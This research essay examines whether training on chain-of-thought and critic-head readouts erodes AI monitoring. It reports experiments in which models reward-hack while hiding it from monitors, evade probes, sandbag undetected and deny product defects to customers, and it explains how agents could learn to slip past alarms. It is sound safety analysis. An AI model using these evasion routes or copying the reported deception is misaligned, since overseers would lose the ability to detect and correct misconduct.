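Each mechanism has its own remedy. "Mind and face" uses one model for the reasoning and another for the answer, so the two share no weights. "Reward targeting" removes the first term from the update for the output penalty. The researchers tested both on three tasks, with ten runs for each result. In each task, they penalised a feature of the answer and measured how often the same feature appeared in the reasoning, which they never penalised.

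| Task | What the penalty looked for in the answer | Result with both remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Submit an answer that the model can reliably get only by reading the program that checks it | Mentions of the checking program | Spillover disappeared and the reward stayed high |
| Factor the derivative of a polynomial | The derivative written out in full | Most of the missing working returned at the same reward |
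| Answer a question whose randomly chosen "correct" answer appears in a hint | Mentions of the hint | Mentions of the hint returned, but the reward fell almost to zero |

Without the remedies, spillover appeared in all three tasks. The first task provides the clearest evidence. The model kept submitting the right answer almost every time, so it must still have been reading the checking program, but its reasoning mentioned doing so less often. The polynomial task is harder to interpret because a model can also find the factors with the product rule, which doesn't require the full derivative. The missing working could therefore partly reflect a real change of method.

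In the hint task, each remedy on its own also reduced the reward. The models were small, with up to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers recommend testing for spillover in frontier models. The text that disappeared was text the models did not need, and the researchers say their results do not contradict earlier evidence that models keep reasoning openly when they need the text to complete a task.

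Leaving critic-head readouts out of the reward may therefore not be enough to protect them. Something close to parametric spillover happens in an agent whose actor and heads share a trunk, because a penalty on conduct also changes features that the heads read. Wong and colleagues' probes drifted in a similar way without any gradient through the probe, although the probe's score was part of the reward. Conditional spillover could affect the thoughts that lead up to an action, because training would make thoughts that tend to precede unpenalised conduct more common.

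### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Training can also make a chain of thought more informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward a model when its reasoning helps to predict its own output. They measure this by mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For each prompt x, the model makes 16 attempts. The basic reward for an attempt with reasoning z and output o is

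log π(o | z, x) − log(average of π(o | z′, x) over the 16 chains of thought z′)

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after the model's actual reasoning but averages 0.2 across the 16 chains of thought, the reward is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, before the software adjusts it for length and scale. If the output is equally likely whatever reasoning precedes it, the reward is zero. Nobody has to label the output as good or bad, and the model gains nothing by making its reasoning sound innocent.

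Anwar and colleagues also show how much such information can help. If I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the fact a monitor wants to know, given the prompt, then

gain in accuracy from reading the reasoning ≤ √(2I)

With I = 0.02, even an ideal monitor can gain at most 20 percentage points over one that sees only the prompt. But the reward measures information about the whole output. Reasoning could contain a lot of information about a program's style and none about whether the program cheats, so a higher reward doesn't guarantee better monitoring of any particular kind of misconduct.

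The team tested the reward on three tasks, each with a loophole. A program could pass by giving fixed answers to two visible tests, any negative number counted as correct on a maths problem, and trivial statements passed when the task was to translate theorems into a formal language. On the maths and theorem tasks, the monitor became much less accurate even when the models trained on the task reward alone, with no penalty on their reasoning. The models wrote what looked like genuine working and then used the loophole.

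Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made the problem worse on all three tasks. On the programming task, the model cheated less for about 400 steps, then resumed cheating once it could evade the monitor. When the team also added the mutual-information reward, the monitor stayed accurate. The model stopped cheating on the programming task, never started on the maths task, and cheated less on the theorem task. The models had 7 billion parameters, and the team had encouraged them to explore the loopholes by showing them examples of cheating before the programming task and putting hints in the maths prompts.

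The same objective can repair reasoning that has already become uninformative. The team took the programming model that cheated most and trained it without any reward from the tests or the monitor, while discouraging large changes in its outputs. The monitor's accuracy recovered to about 79%, its level before reinforcement learning. In another case, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B had learned to hide a product defect from customers. It denied the defect in 75.7% of answers before the extra training and in none afterwards.

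The monitor's accuracy in the customer-service case rose from 72.8% to 100%, but by then the model no longer gave deceptive answers, so a monitor that called every answer honest would also have scored 100%. The result still shows that making the reasoning more informative can change behaviour too, even when the objective includes a term meant to limit such changes.

The main drawback was longer reasoning. When the team first trained gpt-oss-120B to be brief, its median reasoning fell from 886 tokens (short pieces of text) to 256, and a combined score for readability and completeness fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The new objective raised the score to 0.90, but the reasoning grew to 598 tokens. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, an October 2026 follow-up by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, proposes a separate training stage for this purpose and reports that it also improves activation probes' predictions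 of unsafe behaviour.

A critic head already learns from a comparable objective, because training reduces its prediction error whether the outcome is good or bad. Developers could strengthen the pressure toward accuracy by giving that error more weight in the trunk's updates.

However, accuracy is useful only to the extent that the signal is. If developers rewarded the insurance agent itself for accurate readouts, its undetectable lies (plan S) would earn as much of that reward as any honest plan.

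### Current practice and a new decline

By late 2026, OpenAI, the main developer to publish its practice, was still trying to keep models' reasoning from affecting the reward. Its September guidelines for reinforcement learning recommend that automated graders not see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company also checks monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect misconduct, during training and before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

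The rule has been hard to follow. OpenAI accidentally exposed the reasoning to graders in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analysis found no clear loss of monitorability, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The outside reviewers mostly agreed in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. A small amount of pressure on the reasoning may therefore do little visible damage, consistent with the early stage of Baker and colleagues' experiment.

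Monitoring has since become less reliable for other reasons. In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether 13 reasoning models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters. No frontier model succeeded more than 15.4% of the time. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats this as reassuring, because a model that cannot control its reasoning on request probably cannot hide misconduct in it.

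Six months later, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time when its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is also less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggested that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol.

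A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), examined the causes. Models that predict ordinary text better before any further training can solve more problems without written reasoning, and so can models with some newer architectures. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the reasoning, though the March study found that reinforcement learning reduced control more than tenfold in one small open model. None of these causes requires a grader that reads the reasoning. The later study concludes that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

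The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view from its own tests. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes one of the institute's simulations, in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. By contrast, access to the reasoning had greatly improved detection in OpenAI's 2025 experiment.

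Nobody has published the number of records behind that comparison or an explanation for the result. Plausible reasoning may have led the monitor to judge a violation acceptable. The institute also notes that models from the same family may share blind spots.

OpenAI has responded partly by adding other monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that activation probes are now the first layer of its system, before other models review the reasoning and tool use. At the end of November, the company proposed that developers agree on limits to AI capability. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

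### Comparing the text with a readout

A developer can use either a chain of thought or a critic head to learn something about a plan before the agent carries it out, but the two differ in ways that affect how training would change each.

| | Chain of thought | Critic head |
|---|---|---|
| What produces it | The agent writes it as part of its behaviour | A head computes it from the trunk's features |
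| What it can cover | Anything the agent puts into words | One signal that the designers chose |
| Whether decisions depend on it | Often on hard tasks, less on easy ones | Yes for a drive head, no for a monitor-only head |
| What corrects it | Nothing, unless developers add an objective such as mutual information | Prediction error, whenever the signal reveals a mistake |
| Whether pressure on outputs can spill over | Yes, in experiments on small models | Probably through a shared trunk, but untested |

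The critic head's greatest advantage is that further training can correct it. Baker and colleagues could reliably detect cheating by reversing the agent's edits and rerunning the unit tests. If they had also trained a critic head on each failure, the head would have kept learning from these failures after the agent stopped mentioning its edits in its chain of thought. The experiments on cost critics suggest that the head's readouts might still have been too low, but they would probably not have become nearly useless, as the chain of thought did.

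This advantage disappears if the signal depends on the chain of thought. Suppose operators check a random tenth of the agent's solutions and press the misconduct button whenever they find edited tests. An accurate head then predicts 0.1 for a plan to edit the tests and zero for an honest plan, whatever the agent writes in its chain of thought. To save effort, the operators might instead check only solutions with suspicious reasoning. Once the agent's reasoning looks innocent, they stop checking its solutions and no longer press the button. The head correctly learns to predict zero even for plans to edit the tests, so it fails along with the chain-of-thought monitor.

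The chain of thought covers far more than a critic head's readout. OpenAI's monitor found tricks that nobody had listed beforehand, such as recovering the answer from leftover program files or replacing a whole software library so that its checks always passed. A critic head might score such a plan as bad if the plan resembled earlier misconduct, but the number would not describe the trick. A person can also notice that a passage of reasoning is oddly vague, whereas a false readout of zero looks the same as a true one.

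A chain-of-thought monitor, on the other hand, has to interpret text. Anwar and colleagues divide its errors into two kinds. It may misjudge what the agent will do after writing the text, or it may predict the action correctly but fail to recognise it as misconduct. A critic head has less trouble with the first kind because it computes its score from the agent's own features rather than from a written explanation that could be persuasive. It can still make the second kind of error, since it recognises only what it has learned from its training signal.

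Chains of thought and critic-head readouts also differ in what happens as models become more capable. A model that no longer needs to write out its reasoning can omit it. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls and no reasoning text. An agent with critic heads can't omit a readout this way, because the software can calculate one for every thought. But a very capable actor might choose good actions without comparing plans, as it would in the case where Byrnes's argument for instant control is weakest. The heads would still produce readouts, which might be accurate forecasts, but the readouts would no longer explain why the agent acted.

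## Can some heads be kept for monitoring only?

Byrnes notes that any actor-critic agent could have extra "pseudo" value functions used only for monitoring. He doesn't develop the idea but refers readers to the discussion under *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, where commenters named Horde and OpenAI Five. One commenter describes OpenAI Five's prediction heads as "used mostly for interpretability/diagnostics". OpenAI also used two of the three kinds of prediction for other purposes.

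### Horde's demons

Designers use four functions to specify the question that each demon in Horde answers. The policy is what the robot is assumed to do, the reward function gives the amount to add at each step, the termination function determines when the counting stops, and the terminal-reward function gives the amount to add at the end. None of these has to match the robot's real task. For example, designers can predict how many more moves a game will last by setting the reward to 1 per move and the terminal reward to zero.

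Sutton and colleagues tried this on the Critterbot, a wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and nearby objects. One demon predicted how many time steps the robot could drive forward before it reached an obstacle. The robot alternated between driving forward, reversing and resting, and the demon learned from the stretches of forward driving, which is called off-policy learning. Another demon predicted how long the robot would take to stop spinning. When the team lifted the robot off carpet and then set it on a wooden floor, its predictions adjusted each time. The team checked both demons by plotting each prediction against what followed.

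In a further experiment, the robot spun at random while eight demons each learned how to maximise a different sensor reading. The demons had no influence over the robot's movements until the team gave them control after 100,000 steps, when all eight performed almost optimally. Sutton and colleagues also ran thousands of demons in real time on laptops. White, Modayil and Sutton (2012), in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, recall an earlier demonstration that a robot could learn thousands of predictions accurately, but only about one policy at a time.

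Horde's demons computed weighted sums of fixed features, which the designers made by dividing the sensor ranges into overlapping regions. Learning changed only the weights, so no demon could disturb another's inputs. In a modern deep network with a learned trunk, training one head can change the features that the other heads use.

### OpenAI Five's prediction heads

OpenAI Five played Dota 2 as a team of five characters, called heroes. Its main network was an LSTM, which carries information from one moment to the next. OpenAI attached small networks that turned the LSTM's output into forecasts, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

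| Forecast | What the head learned to predict | Did its gradient reach the LSTM? | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | 1 for a win, 0 for a loss | Yes, with a very small weight | Choosing heroes before a game |
| Net worth rank | The hero's final place, from 1 to 5, in its team's ranking by resources | No | Deciding which hero buys shared items |
| Enemy buildings | Whether the hero will soon help destroy a given building | No | None reported |

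The agent trained on 30-second segments, and only the last segment of a game contains the result. In a 40-minute game, the other 79 segments have no true label for the win. OpenAI labelled each of those with the head's own prediction at the end of the segment, so information about the result moved backwards through the game, as it does in temporal-difference learning.

OpenAI discounted the building predictions with a horizon of two minutes. On the usual definition of a horizon, the head should output about 0.37 for a building that is certain to fall in two minutes, the same as for one with a 37% chance of falling immediately. OpenAI warns that these numbers are not calibrated probabilities, so reading them as probabilities would be misleading even if the head worked perfectly.

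OpenAI used the forecasts to study a game from its 2019 match against the world champions. At one point two heroes attacked a tower, and the forecasts that they would help destroy it rose. Their opponents chased them off, and the forecasts fell to zero. Computer-controlled soldiers destroyed the tower half a minute later. So the forecasts tracked the heroes' part in the attack, as OpenAI intended, rather than whether the tower would fall. These examples show what a person can learn from such heads, but not how often the heads were right.

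Only the building heads were used purely for monitoring. Training the win-probability head slightly altered the main network, and a separate program used the head's forecasts for all 4,900,896 possible match-ups to pick heroes. The rank head influenced the game because a script used it to assign purchases. In principle, training could have favoured internal states that led to useful purchases, regardless of the hero's eventual rank.

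### Conditions for a monitor-only head

A head has to meet six conditions to be monitor-only. Each blocks a different route by which the agent could adapt to it.

1. The readout does not count towards the total value. If it did, the agent's search would favour plans that the head misjudges.
2. The readout does not enter the reward or the training loss. If it did, the actor could learn to exploit the head's errors.
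3. The head's prediction error does not train the trunk. If it did, adding the monitor would change the agent.
4. The agent cannot observe the readout. If it could, it might test its plans against the monitor.
5. The head has its own training signal, which the agent gets no reward or penalty for. Otherwise the agent would learn to avoid the signal, and concealment is one way to do that.
6. Developers do not use the readout to choose between training runs, since that would favour agents whose misconduct the head misses.

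The condition that a monitoring head's gradient must not reach the trunk, the network it shares with the policy, has the most evidence. *Wiring Matters* (2026) describes robot policies with a head that predicts affordances, the ways a robot could act on an object. In preliminary experiments, the robots' ability to follow instructions collapsed when the head's gradient reached the trunk, so the researchers blocked it. The agent in *Learning When to Think* (2026) refines its internal representation several times before acting, with a value head at each stage. Even when one stage supplies the action, training on the prediction errors at the other stages alters the shared features and can change how well the agent acts.

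A monitoring head can help the agent evade monitoring if the head's prediction error trains the trunk shared with the actor. For example, training the trunk to predict whether an inspector will catch the agent would give it a good feature for "about to be caught", which the actor could use to avoid inspectors. This is an inference from how shared networks learn, and nobody appears to have tested it.

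Current designs often deliberately let gradients from the heads reach the main network. *SkyNet* (2026) adds heads that predict a game's winner and final rankings so that the network retains information about the outcome, and its planner can also use the predicted chance of winning. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a robotics competition, lets gradients from all its prediction heads through but keeps their weights small. These heads are meant to improve the agent, so developers who want monitors would have to block the gradients or build new heads.

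The drawback of blocking the gradient is that nothing in training pushes the trunk to keep information that only the monitor needs. If the trunk's features account for 60% of the variation in a signal, even the best possible head leaves 40% unexplained. A head with a blocked gradient is in effect a probe that keeps learning from the agent's experience. Byrnes agrees in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* that there is no sharp line between a probe and an extra output head. The probe experiments therefore apply more directly to monitor-only heads than to drive heads.

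Letting the agent see the readout is dangerous because the agent can use it to search for harmful plans that the head misses. Suppose a head misses one harmful plan in 20, and its misses are independent. If the agent can't see the readout, the head catches 95% of its harmful plans. An agent that sees the readout and discards any plan that would set off the alarm needs 20 attempts on average to find a harmful plan that passes, and the head catches none of the harmful plans it carries out.

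A separate training signal is harder to arrange. Auditors could inspect a random sample of an insurance agent's sales, and the developers could use the findings to train only the monitor. The developers would then know about some misconduct and deliberately leave it out of the agent's reward. If they included it, the agent would have a reason to deceive the auditors as well as the customers.

*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) gives an example of protecting an output from training. Its image-recognition model first states whether an object is present and then lists where it is. The researchers used reinforcement learning only on images that contained the object, so "present" was always the right answer. When they included that answer in the policy update, training reinforced it every time, and the model gradually lost its ability to tell when an object was absent. This ability improved when they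 excluded the answer from the update, because training continued to refine the features behind it. The parallel with critic heads is loose, since the model wrote this output itself and the pressure came from one-sided examples instead of a penalty.

### Leaks through the shared trunk

A monitor-only head can meet all six conditions and still lose accuracy because of what developers do to the rest of the agent. Suppose they attach a penalty to another head on the same trunk. If both readouts are weighted sums of the trunk's features, with weights of equal overall size, and the penalty lowers the penalised readout by moving the features directly against its weights, then

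change in the monitor's readout = c × change in the penalised readout

where c is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights. If the penalised readout falls by 0.4 and c is 0.5, the monitor's readout falls by 0.2. The monitor is unaffected only if c is zero. It can recover by learning from its own signal, but a monitor for rare events will stay wrong for longest.

A monitor that predicts the same signal as the penalised head would probably have similar weights, so it would offer little protection. Developers could instead give the monitor its own trunk. But if that trunk received only the agent's observations and actions, the monitor would lose access to the plan the agent was considering.

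Researchers disagree about how far such damage spreads. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* suggests that if probes for one concept break, probes for others may be fine. A commenter on that post expects a detached penalty to spread more damage than a gradient through one probe, because the penalty would lead the agent to learn a general way of avoiding probes, while the gradient would mostly break that one probe. The post treats this as an open question for experiments. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) shows that damage can spread, since a language model trained to evade probes for harmless concepts also evaded safety probes that were not used in its training.

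Penalties on conduct alone can also change the trunk, much as output supervision can make a chain of thought less informative. Byrnes's brain-like design would reduce this problem because it trains beliefs and desires separately, so reward does not directly change the features the heads read. *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (2021) uses a similar division in one version of its agent, where the reinforcement-learning gradient is blocked from the shared representation and only the prediction heads train it.

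Even this separation leaves some connections. The agent still decides what it experiences, and therefore what its world model learns about. Byrnes describes another connection in a footnote added shortly after publication. If the alarm affects the reward and a deceptive plan happens to escape the alarm, policy learning will make that plan more common. It could also reinforce steps that lead part of the way to it. A monitor-only head is meant to avoid this by not affecting the reward, but that becomes difficult once people respond to its alarms.

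### Every alarm can teach the agent something

An agent that keeps learning also learns from interventions. In the insurance example, the agent could sell honestly (P), lie in a familiar way (Q), lie in a way that the head underestimates (R), or tell lies that no customer will discover (S). The task values were 6, 9, 9 and 9, and the readouts were 1, 5, 1 and 0. Suppose the head is now used only for monitoring. An alarm sounds when a readout is above 3, and the operators stop the plan that set it off, so that plan earns nothing.

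Only Q sets off the alarm, so its value to the agent falls from 9 to zero. Nobody has subtracted the readout from the reward, but the agent learns to avoid Q and still prefers R and S to honest selling. In general, if a plan is worth U and the operators stop it with probability q, its expected reward is

(1 − q)U = U − qU

The possibility of being stopped therefore acts as a detached penalty of qU.

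Developers could leave stopped plans out of the actor's training. The actor would then no longer learn directly from Q, but training would still favour lies the head misses. If P, R and S each occur once, their average reward is 8. A method that compares each plan with this average makes P less likely, because its reward is 2 below average, and makes R and S more likely, because theirs are 1 above. When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged answers, their model also learned to cheat in ways the probe missed.

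Another option is to restore a copy of the agent from before the alarm and let it try again, with no memory of being stopped. Suppose the copy chooses P 20% of the time, Q 70% and R 10%. If the operators restore it until no alarm sounds, it will carry out P two-thirds of the time and R one-third. Harmful plans fall from 80% to 33%, but the monitor can't detect any of those that remain, so a developer who looked only at the readouts for completed plans would see nothing wrong.

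Interventions can also corrupt the head. Suppose Q would lead to five complaints, but the operators stop it whenever the readout is above 3. No complaints arrive from a stopped plan, so the head learns to lower its prediction. Once the readout drops below 3, the operators let Q go ahead, five complaints arrive and the readout rises again. If the head learns in small steps, the readout settles near 3, where the average number of complaints matches the prediction:

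5(1 − f) = 3

Here f, the fraction of attempts that the operators stop, comes to 0.4. An alarm that should stop every attempt at Q stops only two in five, because the head accurately predicts what happens after people have intervened.

Horde offers a way around this. A demon's question includes a policy, so designers can ask how many complaints would follow if nobody intervened. Off-policy learning can use the part of each episode before the operators step in. The head still needs some examples of flagged plans that run to the end, and simulation is the safest way to get them.

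These remedies protect the actor or the head, but a brain-like agent also has a world model that learns from everything the agent observes. Even if no reward depends on it, the world model could learn that operators tend to appear after certain thoughts, and the agent could use that knowledge in later plans. Operators can make this pattern harder to learn by delaying some responses and inspecting plans at random, but they can't remove it as long as the alarms affect what they do.

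### Motives or forecasts

Keeping a head out of the agent's choices changes what a developer can learn from it. In the earlier example, plan B had a curiosity readout of 0.9 and a total of 0.8. If curiosity is a drive head with a weight of 1, the developer knows that it contributed 0.9 to the total and that the plan would have scored −0.1 without it. This is true even if the forecast is wrong and the exploration turns out to be dull, because the agent used the number to choose.

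If the curiosity head were monitor-only, a readout of 0.9 would show that the agent was likely to satisfy its curiosity, but not that it chose the plan for that reason. The agent might be exploring because the operator asked it to. It could also choose a plan for a reason that no monitor-only head covers. OpenAI Five's building forecasts have the same limitation, since a hero could expect to help destroy a tower while mainly pursuing an opponent beside it.

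A drive head's readout shows exactly how much that head contributed to a choice, but it is a less reliable forecast of the consequences. Forecasts from a monitor-only head are less likely to be distorted, but they can't explain the choice because the head played no part in it. Developers who want to know the agent's motives therefore have to read the heads whose scores the agent's search is optimizing.

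They can get part of both by training two heads on the same signal and using only one as a drive head. In the earlier model of 100 equally good plans, each of three drive heads read about 0.14 too favourably for the chosen plan. A second head with independent errors would be right on average, so its gap of about 0.14 from the drive head would reveal the overestimate. But if the two heads' errors had a correlation of 0.9, the second head would read about 0.13 too favourably and the gap would shrink to about 0.01. Errors could easily be that correlated in two heads that share a trunk and a training history. Training the heads on different experiences would help, but a small gap would still be weak evidence that the drive head was accurate.

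### Testing whether a readout is still valid

The simplest check, which Sutton and colleagues used on the Critterbot, is to compare a head's forecast with the signal that follows. For a critic head, the error is the readout minus the discounted total of the signals that arrive. Developers have to leave out plans that operators interrupt, or assess them in a simulation, because their signals never arrive. Checking forecasts of rare events also requires a lot of data. If a head accurately predicts a 1% chance of a complaint for each of 1,000 plans, there should be about ten complaints, give or take three. A true rate of 2% would produce about 20, which is a clear difference. With only 100 plans, the expected numbers would be one and two, and chance could easily account for the gap.

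A large error could mean that the head is out of date or that the trunk no longer contains the information. To find out which, developers can freeze the trunk, collect new plans with their signals, train a new head on half of them, and test both it and the old head on the rest.

| Existing head | Fresh head | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The existing head still predicts its signal |
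| Inaccurate | Accurate | The features have moved, and a new head can still use them |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The information is missing or harder to extract, or the signal has become less predictable |
| Accurate | Inaccurate | The fresh head had too little data |

If both heads are inaccurate, a more flexible head or one at another layer may recover the information, as in Fel and colleagues' levels of monitoring. Developers should then discard the fresh head instead of training against it. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that repeatedly retraining a probe and penalising the model based on the probe's output is likely to make the model's representations hard to probe at all.

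The new plans also have to include the situations that worry the developers. In *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026), monitors refitted on ordinary data looked as accurate as the originals on that data but recovered little of their ability to detect a model evading them.

Neither check shows what a penalty does, because an agent's heads might have become less accurate without one. Measuring the penalty's effect requires an experiment. Developers could build an agent with 20 critic heads, penalise ten chosen at random and hold out the other ten. They would train a second agent the same way but without the penalty, repeat both runs with several random seeds, and compare the heads' average errors. The figures below are invented.

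| | Heads chosen for the penalty | Held-out heads |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained without the penalty | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Agent trained with the penalty | 0.25 | 0.14 |

In this case, the penalty raised the error of the penalised heads by 0.15 and the error of the held-out heads by 0.04. A developer who compared the two groups only within the penalised agent would find a difference of 0.11 and miss the 0.04 increase they share. The experiment could also show whether a held-out head's error rises more when its weights are similar to a penalised head's, as the cosine formula predicts for an attached penalty. Testing every head on the same recorded plans, as well as on new ones, would separate changes in the features from changes in which plans the agent chooses.

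A head can pass all these tests and still miss serious harm, because each test uses the head's own signal as the standard. For the insurance agent's undetectable lies (S), the existing head, a fresh head and a held-out head would all correctly predict no complaints. If complaints reveal only half of the harm, a head that forecasts complaints perfectly would still get the best possible score in every test.

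In a simulation, developers can avoid this by recording all the harm, passing only part of it to the heads, and measuring how much the heads miss. For a deployed agent, they need to audit plans at random, without relying on complaints or alarms. If auditors examine 300 randomly chosen plans and find no hidden harm, they can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 1% of plans, provided they would have recognised it.

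## When, if ever, should developers train on a readout?

Developers who trust a readout still have to decide what to do when it indicates a problem. Most of the debate concerns language models, where the monitor is a probe or a reader of the chain of thought. Some researchers would never train on what such a monitor finds, some would use it only to reject finished models, and others would train on it under certain conditions. Byrnes argues that rewards based only on visible behaviour will eventually produce agents that deceive people, which is a reason to let the reward depend on an agent's thoughts. Calculations in the worked examples below are new unless a source is named.

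### The most forbidden technique

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the strictest answer in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He would have developers train only on a model's final output, never on the method the model used to produce it or on the technique people use to learn about that method.

His reason is that developers rely on T to find out that a model is misbehaving. Before they train on T, a clean result is evidence that the model behaves well, because most misbehaving models would have failed. Training on T rewards both models that behave well and misbehaving models that T can't detect, so developers can no longer tell from a clean result which kind they have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made the same point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

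Developers can easily miss the damage from training on a readout. According to Mowshowitz, fooling a monitor is usually harder to learn than behaving well, so a little training pressure improves the model, and only much more teaches it to evade. Baker and colleagues saw this pattern when they penalised incriminating reasoning. Developers who looked only at the early results would conclude that the method works. Developers also get a better-looking model immediately, while much of the long-term harm falls on other people.

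Mowshowitz thinks that blocking gradients through the chain of thought is not enough, and he quotes a joke whose point is that selection pressure remains. Baker and colleagues had a similar concern that developers who fix only the loopholes their monitor reveals may push the model towards loopholes the monitor can't find, although the team had seen no evidence of this.

Taken literally, this reasoning would prevent developers from ever acting on an alarm, because any response that affects a model applies some pressure. But Mowshowitz seems to rule out only direct training. He calls the pressure available from T "precious" and tells developers to use it wisely, which suggests that he accepts weaker uses in limited amounts.

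The rule is also hard to apply to an actor-critic agent, because the error that trains the actor already includes the readouts of all the drive heads. Developers can't remove those readouts without giving up the critic. They can follow the rule for monitor-only heads and avoid adding further penalties to drive heads, but drive heads are under some pressure from the start.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour. This includes training with a grader that scores only outputs, which a model can also learn to fool. He sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals.

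Bronson Schoen answered in a comment that developers need to keep at least one detector out of training. If they train on behaviour, they can still check the chain of thought that led to it, and then the activations behind that, but once they train on the activations, they have nothing further back to check. Nanda replied that developers can monitor activations in many ways, which may not all fail together. For example, training that defeats probes might not defeat activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's activations.

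Nanda also doubted in early 2026 that developers had much to lose by training on a readout, because he did not yet trust any lie detector. They have more to lose now that OpenAI uses activation probes as the first layer of its monitoring.

### Rejecting finished models

Developers could instead train without the monitor and use it only to decide whether to keep the result. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (Matt MacDermott, 2025) defends this with an example. In it, developers have a list of training methods, only 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended. Their monitor passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. But a misaligned model that fails needs only a small change to its weights to pass.

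If the developers penalise failure during training, training will probably make that small change, and a model that passes will still have only about a 10% chance of being aligned. If they keep the test out of training, discard each model that fails and try another method at random, Bayes' rule gives

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence. Bob puts up a poster with the sentence and the prize, so people who speak no French look up the translation. Both use the same test, but Bob's poster gives people a reason to prepare for it.

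A developer with a better monitor and better training methods would do much better than 50%. Suppose that 78% of all training runs are sound, 20% are misaligned and flagged by a critic head, and 2% are misaligned and unflagged. If the developers discard every flagged run, the misaligned share of those that pass is

2% / (78% + 2%) = 2.5%

compared with 22% of all runs. They need 1.25 runs on average to get one that passes.

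This calculation assumes that the head never flags a sound run, that its readout played no part in training, and that each new run is a fresh draw with the same chances as the last. The developers also need an independent audit to know the figures, because the head's readout doesn't show the 2% that it misses.

After a flagged run, developers would probably change the training method instead of trying the same one again, which breaks the assumption that each run is a fresh draw. Some changes would make the next run sound, and others would only hide the misalignment from the head. Suppose developers keep changing the method until the same head flags nothing, and a fraction h of the runs it used to flag are now misaligned and unflagged. Every run then passes, and the misaligned share is 2% + 20% × h.

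| Share of formerly flagged runs that are now hidden | Misaligned share of runs that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 1 in 40 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 4% |
| Half | 12% |
| All | 22% |

Redesign gives a better result than discarding only if it hides fewer than one in 40 of the formerly flagged runs. The threshold is the same if redesign removes only some of the flags and developers discard the runs that are still flagged. Developers can't use the head to determine which row of the table applies to them, because it flags nothing in any row.

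Even without redesign, the runs may not be independent. A commenter on MacDermott's post pointed out that many methods will work if alignment is easy, and perhaps none will if it is hard. Suppose his 10% is an average of two equally likely cases, one in which 20% of methods work and one in which none do. Developers who keep trying until a model passes will then get an aligned one only about 35% of the time, because if no method works, they continue until a misaligned model passes. A long series of failures should therefore make them doubt the whole list of methods.

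MacDermott accepts that a weak test achieves little. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Several good tests would help if their errors were independent. In his main example, passing a second test of the same quality would raise the chance that a model is aligned from 50% to 90%. But only 18% of models pass the single test, so developers would need between five and six full training runs on average to get one that passes, a huge cost for a frontier model.

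A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment. Some proxies are more useful in training and others in reserve, and the ones developers leave out of training determine how well they can measure alignment afterwards. On this view, MacDermott's example is a reason to keep some good detectors out of training, but not all of them.

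### Training under stated conditions

Goodfire makes the most developed case for training on internals, starting from the fact that a model can succeed at a task for the wrong reasons. One model may solve the problem while another reads the tests, and both earn the same reward. Developers can add examples that rule out particular shortcuts, but they can't anticipate every shortcut.

Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applicants. An outside judge can see that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but not whether the model's score depends on it, because that dependence is inside the model. Developers could sometimes check by changing the gender in the résumé and comparing the scores. They have no equally simple test for an agent's motives, such as whether it helps its operator only to win approval.

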